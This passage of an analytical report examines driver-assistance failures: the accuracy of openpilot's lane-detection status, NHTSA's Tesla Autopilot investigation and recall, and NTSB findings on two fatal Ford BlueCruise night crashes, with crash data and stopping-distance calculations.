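A silent second is one in which the status is "detected" but openpilot's confidence is low. Honda's figures are much better, but they come from 80 one-minute clips of a single model, and the makes were not driven on the same roads. The figures are stronger evidence that a fuller warning is technically possible than that Hondas in general provide one.

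Most "not detected" readings were wrong. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 seconds, with 130 degraded and 870 not. A sensitivity of 0.47 gives 61 correct warnings. A specificity of 0.84 means that the status is wrong in 16% of the other 870 seconds, which gives 139 false warnings. Of the 200 warnings, only 61 are right:

(0.13 × 0.47) ÷ (0.13 × 0.47 + 0.87 × 0.16) ≈ 0.30

The false warnings outnumber the correct ones because there are far more seconds without degradation than with it. On easier roads, an even smaller share of warnings would be correct. If only 2% of seconds were degraded and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be about 6%.

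A "detected" reading on the dashboard was right 92% of the time. The markings were readable in 87% of seconds overall, so a driver who assumed they were readable without checking the dashboard would have been right almost as often.

The status also depended more on the car than on the road. The car model alone predicted the status with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the markings, light, weather, traffic, speed and bends raised the score only to 0.80. On faded lines, the share of "not detected" seconds rose from 14% to 23% for Hyundai and from 5% to 9% for Honda, but fell from 31% to 21% for Toyota.

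Toyota's surprising result is easier to understand if losing a line is treated separately from finding it again. If a system's status switches to "not detected" at rate λ₁ and back at rate λ₂, the system spends λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂) of the time in "not detected". Toyota's status switched to "not detected" about as often on faded lines as on clear ones but seems to have switched back sooner, although that difference could be due to chance. Hyundai's interruptions lasted longer on faded lines, with a median of 14 seconds against 5 on clear ones. A test that measures only the total time without a lane can't distinguish frequent interruptions from long ones.

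### How far the result depends on openpilot

The hidden state that the model infers closely matches openpilot's confidence, which was low in 80% of the seconds that the model classed as degraded and almost never in the rest. A simple count gives much the same result as the model. The status was "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds with low openpilot confidence, or 45%.

Yang and colleagues considered whether the two cameras might fail together, since they film the same road. Shared errors would make the status look better than it is, and allowing for them lowered its sensitivity from 47% to between 39% and 45%. Changing the cutoff for low confidence also made little difference.

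Bends could bias the result the other way, making the car's status look worse than it is, and the researchers' check does not cover them. Openpilot's confidence tended to be lower on sharper bends, and drivers steer harder there, so two of the three signals could agree because the road turned rather than because the lines were hard to see. As a next step, the researchers propose having people judge a sample of the video, which would help settle the matter.

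### What happened in the silent seconds

The 216 silent seconds add up to more than three and a half minutes in each hour of this difficult driving. In 78% of them, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp, slow turn that few people would expect lane centering to handle. The median speed was 29 km/h (18 mph).

The other 22%, or 48 seconds an hour, are more worrying because the driver was applying little force to the wheel, which the researchers treat as not being in control. Nearly two thirds of these seconds were on straight road. Over the next three seconds, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane had a median of 12.2 centimetres. The median was 4.2 centimetres when the status read "detected", openpilot was confident and the driver was also not in control.

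Part of that gap comes from differences in speed, bends and vehicle model. After adjusting for these, Yang and colleagues estimated the extra variation at 5.4 centimetres, or about 60%, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 7.0 centimetres. Cars moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of the silent cases, compared with 6% of the others.

Some of this movement may be measurement noise. Openpilot supplied the measurements of lane position, which become noisier when its confidence is low, as it was by definition in every silent second. The researchers point out that the difference was as large by day and on clear markings, where the readings should be most reliable. This makes noise a less likely explanation, but openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too. An independent position measurement, such as precise satellite positioning, could distinguish noise from real movement.

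The sample is also small, with only 500 silent seconds when the driver was not in control. Only 55 of those were on highways, where people use lane centering most. As with the steering-wheel sensor in Huang's Tesla, low force does not show that a driver was inattentive.

Drivers did not appear to respond to the status. They steered hard more often after a "not detected" reading, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how sharply the road turned.

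A separate system might warn drivers before lane keeping fails. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents one that uses an AI model to forecast failures one to three seconds ahead and explain the reason in a short sentence. Its predictions were right 69.8% of the time, and its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed failures, was 58.6%. If the two kinds of error were equally common, about four in ten alarms would be false and the system would miss about four in ten failures. At 70 mph, the warning would come 31 to 94 metres before the failure, and a driver who also has to read the explanation would have little of that distance left to react.

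### Fewer warnings at night

After adjusting for other conditions, Yang and colleagues found that the status was "not detected" in 12% of seconds at night and 21% by day. The odds at night were 0.42 times the daytime odds, but the 95% interval (0.16 to 1.16) includes no difference. The drop at night was statistically clear for Hyundai and Honda but not for Toyota. Honda's status was "not detected" in one of its 1,475 night-time seconds.

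The simplest explanation is that lines are easier to detect on a dry, dark road, as the rural Croatian drives in *A Comparison of Lane Marking Detection Quality and View Range* suggested. Openpilot also had low confidence somewhat less often after dark in Yang and colleagues' sample, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

But a lower rate of reported failures at night does not prove that the system detects lane lines better in the dark. The night drives may have covered better roads in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The status may also miss more failures in the dark, and the study does not give its sensitivity for day and night separately. The status also does not alert a driver to an unlit car stopped between clearly visible lines.

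The Minneapolis drives gave mixed results by day and night. At one ramp the Toyota drove normally by day but pulled onto the ramp at night, while at another site the Ford pulled toward the ramps by day but drove normally at night. Pike and colleagues list only one observation for each car, site and time of day, so these differences may be due to chance.

How far ahead a camera detects lane lines at night seems to depend on the paint. In Croatia, a camera could follow the middle line farther ahead by day than at night, but Pike and colleagues found that detection reached farther at night on a Minnesota test road. The Minnesota lines were mostly new and wide, which may explain the difference.

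Babić, Babić and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions*, measured how much headlight light the middle lines on Croatian roads reflected back toward the car. In 95% of the stretches where the camera detected the line with at least medium confidence, the paint measured at least 55 millicandelas per lux per square metre. In 95% of the stretches with high-confidence detection, it measured at least 88. Paint below 100 shortened the distance at which the camera could follow the line, while paint well above 100 brought no clear further gain.

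Those thresholds apply to dry roads, and rain raises them. In tests described in *Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles*, a camera recognised yellow lines every time by day, even in rain. At night, in rain falling at 20 millimetres an hour, it recognised yellow lines that scored 76 only 50% of the time, although that score would have passed the lower Croatian threshold. In the same conditions, blue lines needed a score of at least 130 to keep recognition above 70%.

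Yang and colleagues' sample provides little evidence about wet roads. The Honda clips include no driving on wet roads, and none of the silent seconds with the driver not in control were on a wet surface. For all makes together, the odds of a "not detected" reading were 2.63 times as high on wet roads, with an interval from 0.67 to 10.34, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third in the odds to a tenfold rise.

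*Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* summarises older Swedish tests of a Volvo S80's lane departure warning. On main roads, the system detected about 99% of the markings by day and on dry nights, but 92% on wet nights. On secondary roads, detection was 80% by day and very low on wet nights on some roads where the markings contrasted little with the surface and had no reflective material. A low sun cut detection to as little as 50%.

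## Tesla Autopilot crashes after dark and on slippery roads

Between January 2018 and July 2021, eleven Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were responding to earlier incidents. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot (PE21020), covering an estimated 765,000 cars.

Most of the crashes in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) happened after dark, but crews had marked the scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. In every case, either Autopilot or its adaptive cruise control was on as the Tesla approached.

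The agency's files contain no explanation of why the sensors missed such conspicuous scenes. Radar's usual difficulty with stationary objects may account for some of the crashes, and flashing lights may make it harder for a camera to recognise the vehicle they are mounted on. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, so Tesla was evidently working on the problem.

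### Hands on the wheel and no reaction

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, on 8 June 2022. By then it had dropped one of the original crashes, in which the Tesla hit an unlit vehicle parked out of traffic, and added six others. Some of the six involved trucks that carry a crash cushion to protect road crews.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Tesla designed Autosteer for. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers 250 metres in that time. The forward collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, but only just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact.

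In all eleven crashes with detailed logs, the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel and so had no sign that anything was wrong with the driver. Yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Only two had received an alert in the last five minutes, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. Huang's Tesla in Mountain View, by contrast, had stopped detecting his hands before it hit the barrier.

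NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of all kinds and set aside 85 of them because external factors caused them or the data were insufficient. In about half of the other 106, the main factor was a driver who did not intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was driving in conditions that the owner's manual warns about, such as rain, snow, ice or roads other than limited-access highways.

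Detailed logs were available for 43 crashes in this larger group, and in 37 of them the driver had hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This is weaker evidence of attentive supervision than it seems, because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel only in alarm.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Before closing its engineering analysis on 25 April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators used video, event data recorders and logs to examine the 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 crashes over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

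| NHTSA's classification | To Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unintentionally overrode the steering | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| **Relevant crashes** | **251** | **216** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
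| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **All crashes** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

More than half of the crashes collected therefore did not count toward the findings. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, refers to "at least 13" fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. The number could be higher, because four other fatal crashes had too little information to judge. The crashes with Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more ambitious system, were not part of this case. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into how that system performs in poor visibility.

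Frontal collisions made up 32% of the earlier crashes but only 13% of the later ones, while losses of traction rose from 12% to 18%. The evidence for the two periods came from different sources, so these shifts could reflect a change in which crashes reached NHTSA, rather than Autopilot becoming better at avoiding obstacles and worse on wet roads.

The 2024 analysis doesn't separate day from night either, so its published table doesn't show how many of the 211 frontal collisions happened after dark. The evidence that darkness mattered comes from the emergency-scene crashes that started the investigation.

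### Frontal collisions and the time available to react

A frontal collision of this kind happens only when the car's software fails to detect or plan for something ahead and the driver isn't watching. Because neither the software nor the driver brakes, the Tesla hits the obstacle at high speed, which is presumably why all 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA judged relevant are in this category.

For 109 of the 143 earlier frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

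| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Whether that was long enough depends on speed and grip. To stop short of a stationary object, a driver needs to see it at least

t = r + v ÷ 2a

seconds ahead, where r is the reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. Suppose the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds at 70 mph. With the very hard braking on dry road that NTSB assumed in its Ford calculation, about 8.6 m/s², the answer is 3.3 seconds. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², it is 4.6 seconds. A watchful driver could therefore probably have stopped in most of the 59 crashes with five seconds or more, and in some of those with less. Night makes this harder, because a driver may see lights well before realising that the vehicle carrying them is stationary.

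NHTSA had enough data on 135 incidents to see what the driver did. In 82% of them, the driver started braking less than a second before the crash or did not brake at all, and in 78% the driver started steering that late or did not steer at all. Even a full second of very hard braking slows a car by only about 19 mph.

In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, another Model Y had seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The agency concluded from public information that an attentive driver could have avoided that collision or made it less severe.

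The closing summary describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving "adequate time" to avoid or mitigate the collision, but the published timings cover only 109 of them, and eight of those left less than two seconds. NHTSA argues that prompt braking could still have made those eight crashes less severe, which is reasonable, but mitigating a crash is much easier than avoiding one.

### Losing grip on wet roads

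Automated steering depends on the tyres as much as a person's steering does. On a flat bend of radius R, the highest speed at which a car can follow the lane is

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. At 70 mph, a bend with a 500-metre radius requires a μ of about 0.2. Wet asphalt normally offers more than that, but a tyre that rides up on a film of water, known as hydroplaning, may have much less. If the front tyres slide, the car runs wide. If the rear tyres slide, it spins. Lane centering can identify the lane perfectly in either case and have almost no means of staying in it.

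NHTSA examined 53 low-traction crashes in detail and found that the car generally left its lane almost immediately after losing lane centering, and often hit a barrier. Watching the road does little good at that point. The driver can do more to prevent a crash earlier, when choosing whether to use Autopilot in the rain and at what speed. A person driving by hand might slow down on seeing standing water, but cruise control tends to hold the set speed.

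NHTSA treated these crashes as cases of use "outside of Tesla's recommendations". According to Tesla's recall filing, Autosteer may warn the driver, restrict speed or tell the driver to take over when conditions worsen. If it did any of these things before these crashes, that did not prevent them.

Of the three types of crash, this one gives the least support for blaming the automation. Drivers also hydroplane with Autopilot off, and NHTSA's files contain no count of how often they do so in the same cars and weather. Better monitoring of the driver's attention also seems least likely to help with this type.

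### Switching off the steering by accident

Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and a push strong enough to overcome the resistance switched Autosteer off. Cruise control stayed on and kept the car at the same speed, so a driver who missed the change on the display could easily believe the car was still steering itself.

At 70 mph, a car angled one degree from its lane moves sideways about 55 centimetres a second and would start to leave a typical highway lane in less than two seconds. Of the 55 override crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. In some, the driver had pushed past the override threshold once and the car drifted out of its lane, while in others a series of smaller inputs changed the car's heading.

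The hands-on-wheel check may have made such accidents more likely. Drivers got an alert if they put too little force on the wheel, but too much force switched Autosteer off. A driver who tugged at the wheel to satisfy the check could plausibly have switched it off by mistake, though NHTSA doesn't say how often this happened.

In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself. The agency thought Tesla's design, by contrast, could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and had few limits on where it could be used. It also objected to the name Autopilot; other makers preferred words like "assist".

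### What crashes without mileage can establish

The 467 crashes cannot show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous per mile than driving by hand, because that comparison requires the number of crashes per mile for each. NHTSA wrote that gaps in the data Tesla's cars send back left Autopilot's true crash rate uncertain, and it declined to rely on a simple comparison of crash counts between manufacturers.

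Crash records can't show how often drivers fail to supervise. In a hypothetical 10,000 occasions on which Autopilot misses a hazard, 9,900 drivers respond promptly, though 20 of them crash anyway, and the other 100 do nothing and crash. An investigator who sees only the 120 crashes will find that 83% of the drivers did nothing, close to the share NHTSA reported for drivers who braked late or not at all, even though 99% of all the drivers responded promptly. The real share could be far better or far worse than 99%, and the crash records would look much the same.

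A comparison with ordinary driving would also help, because people who drive into stopped vehicles without automation presumably brake late quite often too. NHTSA's analysis gives no matching figures for Teslas driven by hand.

NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to find a defect, because its case was that Autopilot accepted drivers as engaged when they were not, and individual crashes can prove that. If a log shows that a driver had hands on the wheel, received no alerts and didn't react to a scene visible for eight seconds, the system's check on driver engagement failed. One such crash might be an anomaly, but the same pattern across every Tesla model and hardware version points to the design.

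Whether such a failure creates an unreasonable risk is then partly a judgement. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it said that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. That seems right for a system that works only if the driver supervises it. The crashes don't show how many of them a better check would have prevented, and the recall that followed depended on the answer.

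### The recall and Tesla's objection

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, almost every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. The remedy was a free over-the-air software update. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

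NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion", which is true of the sentence about controls but leaves out the disagreement. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, describes the recall as voluntary. NHTSA had not ordered it, but Tesla filed only after seven weeks of meetings in which the agency set out what it expected.

Tesla's main argument is that the driver operates the car and must keep hands and attention on the task at all times, which is a correct description of Level 2. Many of the drivers in NHTSA's files evidently broke that rule, since they did not react to things they had ample time to see. "Misuse" is a fair word for using Autosteer in heavy rain against the manual's advice, but it fits poorly for the eleven logged crashes at emergency scenes, where the drivers were on the right kind of road and had passed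 the only attention test the car applied.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes in the update:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the steering is off | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls such as signals |
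| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers are repeatedly inattentive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The investigation began with cars that did not brake for fire engines. None of the five changes improves detection of stopped vehicles or deals directly with wet roads.

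### Whether the update worked

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction and five followed an unintended override.

Those 20 crashes came to light in about four and a half months, or between four and five a month, compared with 216 relevant crashes in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The update may have helped, but the count was preliminary. The update also did not reach every car at once, so there were fewer updated cars on the road in those months than the recall total.

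In tests at the agency's own research centre with the cabin camera covered, technicians found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. The same may well be true of cars that have no cabin camera, although the letter does not report a test of one.

The change aimed at override crashes had a more obvious weakness, because in cars already on the road it was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. Drivers could also turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had altered the closer monitoring after introducing it, and why the recall left out two related updates, one meant to reduce hydroplaning crashes and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that become turn-only.

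Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The crash files cannot establish Tesla's motive, but the update is harder to defend as a full repair because the setting is optional. The researcher Missy Cummings doubted that monitoring could solve the problem at all. She told Fortune (2024) that you can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head".

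By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not show how many drivers turned on the optional setting or whether crashes fell.

In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage data that could help answer the second question. The data had to cover miles driven with and without Autopilot, monthly from January 2021 and then weekly after the recall, and separate cars with the update from those without it. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to supply it. The query appears to be still open in December 2026, with no published finding on whether the update worked. CBT News still counted Autopilot among NHTSA's current Tesla investigations when it reported on a new Full Self-Driving case in October 2025.

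## Ford BlueCruise: two fatal night crashes into stopped cars

NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed its engineering analysis of Autopilot. Two Mustang Mach-Es being driven hands-free had hit stopped cars on highways at night, eight days apart, killing three people. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024) covered an estimated 130,050 cars.

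The crashes resemble the Autopilot collisions at emergency scenes, but the Fords monitored their drivers with a camera instead of relying on steering-wheel force. Neither driver braked or steered, although the system classified each as attentive in the five seconds before the crash.

### San Antonio, 9:48 p.m.

On 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend. BlueCruise was on, and the central screen was giving him directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was in the middle of three lanes on Interstate 10, where the limit was 70 mph. The night was clear, and the road was dry, straight and lit by lamps about every 270 feet (82 metres) along the median.

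A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. Another driver, who estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph, reached it first and narrowly avoided it by changing lanes. She saw in her mirror that the Ford had hit the Honda between 5 and 15 seconds later, by her varying estimates. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph. The Honda spun and overturned, and its 56-year-old driver died. The Ford driver had minor injuries.

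The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the legal limit for driving in Texas, so he may have passed out. The car may instead have broken down or run out of fuel.

Neither the witness nor the Ford driver remembered any lights on the Honda. But its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and one bulb had a stretched filament, which happens when a crash jolts the filament while it is hot. This showed that a brake or parking light had been on at impact. The Honda was probably lit, though its lights may not have made it obvious that the car was stopped.

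Police checked the Ford driver at the scene and found no sign of intoxication. He told them, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road but might have glanced at the navigation screen. The NTSB obtained records for only one of his two phones, so it could not entirely rule out phone use, but the camera data suggest he was looking at the navigation screen.

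### Philadelphia, 3:16 a.m.

On 3 March, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra pulled up behind it to help. Both cars were in a long-term work zone, but no crew was there that night. The state had shifted the lanes, narrowed them to 11 feet and lowered the limit from 55 to 45 mph, with signs at four places on the approach. The road curved to the right over a slight crest. The nearest lamps stood 170 feet before the crash site and 114 feet beyond it, so little light fell directly on the stopped cars.

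A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, went out of control and hit the barriers. Moments later, the Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars hit a Toyota Corolla passing in the next lane. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had minor injuries. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The car's data show that hands-free BlueCruise came on 86 seconds before the crash, when the car was going 78 mph.

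She had been drinking. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so NTSB divided this figure by 1.2, then added back what her body would have eliminated in the meantime, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams an hour:

0.126 ÷ 1.2 + 3.5 × (0.01 to 0.025) ≈ 0.14 to 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes impairment at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent. A second test also found cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken. A frequent user can have the same level in the blood long after the effects have worn off.

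The car's inward-facing camera saved one picture, two seconds before impact. It shows the driver facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone. Her phone records show no call or text message at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using an app. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was pending, with no trial date.

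### Why neither car braked

Either the cruise control or automatic emergency braking could have slowed the Fords, but the cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed. NTSB gives the cutoff as above 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the second stage of its investigation, gives it as 62 mph or more. Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were traveling faster than 65 mph. Even at the 70 mph limit in San Antonio, the cruise control would not have responded to the stopped car, but at the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia it could have.

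Ford's reason was the risk of false braking. It told NTSB that longer ranges bring "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". If cruise control slows a car at a moderate 3 m/s², the car needs about 610 feet (186 metres) to stop from 74.7 mph, so the software would have to determine from that far away whether a radar echo came from a car in its lane or a roadside sign. Ford also told NTSB that it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

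That argument is weaker at 200 feet, where emergency braking would have to act. The owner's manual sets no such cutoff for emergency braking. According to the manual, the function can detect vehicles, including stationary ones, at speeds up to the car's maximum, though darkness and other conditions can reduce performance. A careful reader could reasonably have expected more from the car than Ford did. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect any current system combining radar and camera to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these.

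The Philadelphia car recorded what its software had identified as the vehicle ahead, five times a second for the last two seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the software |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving, 233 feet away and about 15 feet to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 49 feet away |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 26 feet away |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which was already out of the lane, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The software rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5 and applies the emergency brakes only at 5. It rated the Elantra 0. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before impact, but nobody knows whether the warning sounded.

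The NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone, because the forward camera never reported a threat. But an image the camera saved a second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera was not blocked, and it received enough light for an investigator to make out the car afterwards, even in a small, coarse image. The camera system therefore probably failed to recognize the car, though the cause could be the darkness, the car's slight angle or something else.

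The software detected the Elantra so late that even full braking from that instant would have reduced the Ford's speed by less than 9 mph.

Much less is known about the San Antonio car because the module that should have stored the same data recorded nothing about the crash. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested emergency braking.

### Braking from 146 feet

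NTSB estimated how much an emergency stop could have helped in San Antonio. It began with 62 mph, the highest speed from which a coming US standard will require cars to avoid a stationary vehicle completely. It assumed a dry, level road, braking at 1 g (32.2 feet per second, per second) and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. The distance needed to stop is then roughly

d = 0.2v + v² ÷ 2g

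At 62 mph, or 90.9 feet per second, this gives 18 + 128 = 146 feet. (Averaged over the whole distance, including the delay, the braking comes to about 8.6 m/s².)

The NTSB calculates that a car braking from 74 mph at the same point would still hit the stationary car at about 39 mph. The simple formula gives about 42 mph, and the difference probably comes from how the agency modelled the first 0.2 seconds.

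An extra 12 mph at the start leaves about 40 mph at impact because a car's energy grows with the square of its speed. At 74 mph the car carries 42% more energy than at 62, but the brakes can remove only a limited amount over a given distance, and all the excess remains at impact. To stop from 74 mph, the car would have to start braking about 205 feet away.

Slowing to 39 mph would still greatly reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury. According to research that NTSB cites, that risk in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. Those figures have little bearing on the Philadelphia crash, where one man was on foot and the other was halfway out of his car.

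The calculation also assumes that the car detects the obstacle 146 feet away, about 1.3 seconds before impact at 74 mph. The Philadelphia car detected the Elantra at a third of that distance.

### What the inward-facing camera counted as attention

Ford's driver monitoring system sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel and the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as looking at the road. After the driver has looked at other zones for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look at the road, the alerts become more insistent, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

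A single forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally restarts the five-second timer, so a driver can look away for most of a journey without getting an alert.

The San Antonio driver's last five seconds show how this works in practice. The camera sampled his gaze five times a second:

| Seconds before impact | Distance from the Honda at the start | Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 548 feet | Central screen | 1.4 s |
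| 3.6 to 3.2 | 394 feet | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 351 feet | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 feet | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 131 feet | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | 22 feet | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum recommended by NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices. A check that measures each glance separately will miss this pattern, because the danger came from how little time he spent looking at the road between glances.

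The only picture of him, taken two seconds before impact, shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. This could mean he was falling asleep, but the picture was taken during his longest look at the screen, and eyes looking down can seem nearly shut. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

He had also received two alerts with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each means that he had just looked away for five or eight seconds, but the data do not show which. The NTSB adds these to the four seconds at the end and concludes that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. However, most of the first glance came before that period, so the alerts and the final recording account for only 10 to 13 seconds within it. The true total may well be higher, because there is no detailed record of his gaze between the alerts.

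In Philadelphia, the system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But the camera estimates the direction of a driver's gaze and cannot tell what the driver is focusing on. NTSB put another person in a similar Mach-E and confirmed that the system could mistake attention to a nearby object for attention to the road. The Philadelphia driver had also received an alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. Three seconds after the alert, the system registered her eyes as back on the road, and it gave no further alerts.

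The system seems to have alerted the San Antonio driver as designed when he looked away for long enough. His second alert came while he still had time to stop.

### Twelve seconds of clear road

The San Antonio driver had an unobstructed view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 109.6 feet a second, so he had

1,300 ÷ 109.6 ≈ 11.9 seconds

before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as NTSB assumed needs about 373 feet, or 3.4 seconds, to stop. That leaves about eight and a half seconds in which to notice the Honda and realise that it is not moving.

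The car travels 548 of the 1,300 feet during a single five-second glance away from the road. If the driver looks back for a fifth of a second and then away for another five seconds, the car is about 180 feet from the Honda, too close to stop even if the driver then brakes instantly. If each glance away ends just short of five seconds, the monitoring system gives no alert.

The alert eight seconds before the crash meant the driver had already been looking away for at least five seconds. He was therefore probably looking away when the Honda came into view, and for nearly four seconds after that. When the alert sounded, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead. If he had looked up and kept watching, he would have had more than four and a half seconds to recognise the danger before he had to react.

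The driver's next recorded look at the road began 394 feet from the Honda, almost exactly where he needed to start reacting in order to stop. It lasted 0.4 seconds, and then he looked back at the screen. When he next looked at the road, at 175 feet, it was too late to stop, although he might have been able to swerve.

In Philadelphia, the curve and the crest limited the clear view to about 524 feet. The speed therefore mattered far more there:

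| | At 72.4 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first clear view to impact | 4.9 s | 7.9 s |
| Time needed to react and stop | 3.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Time left to recognise the danger | 1.6 s | 5.2 s |

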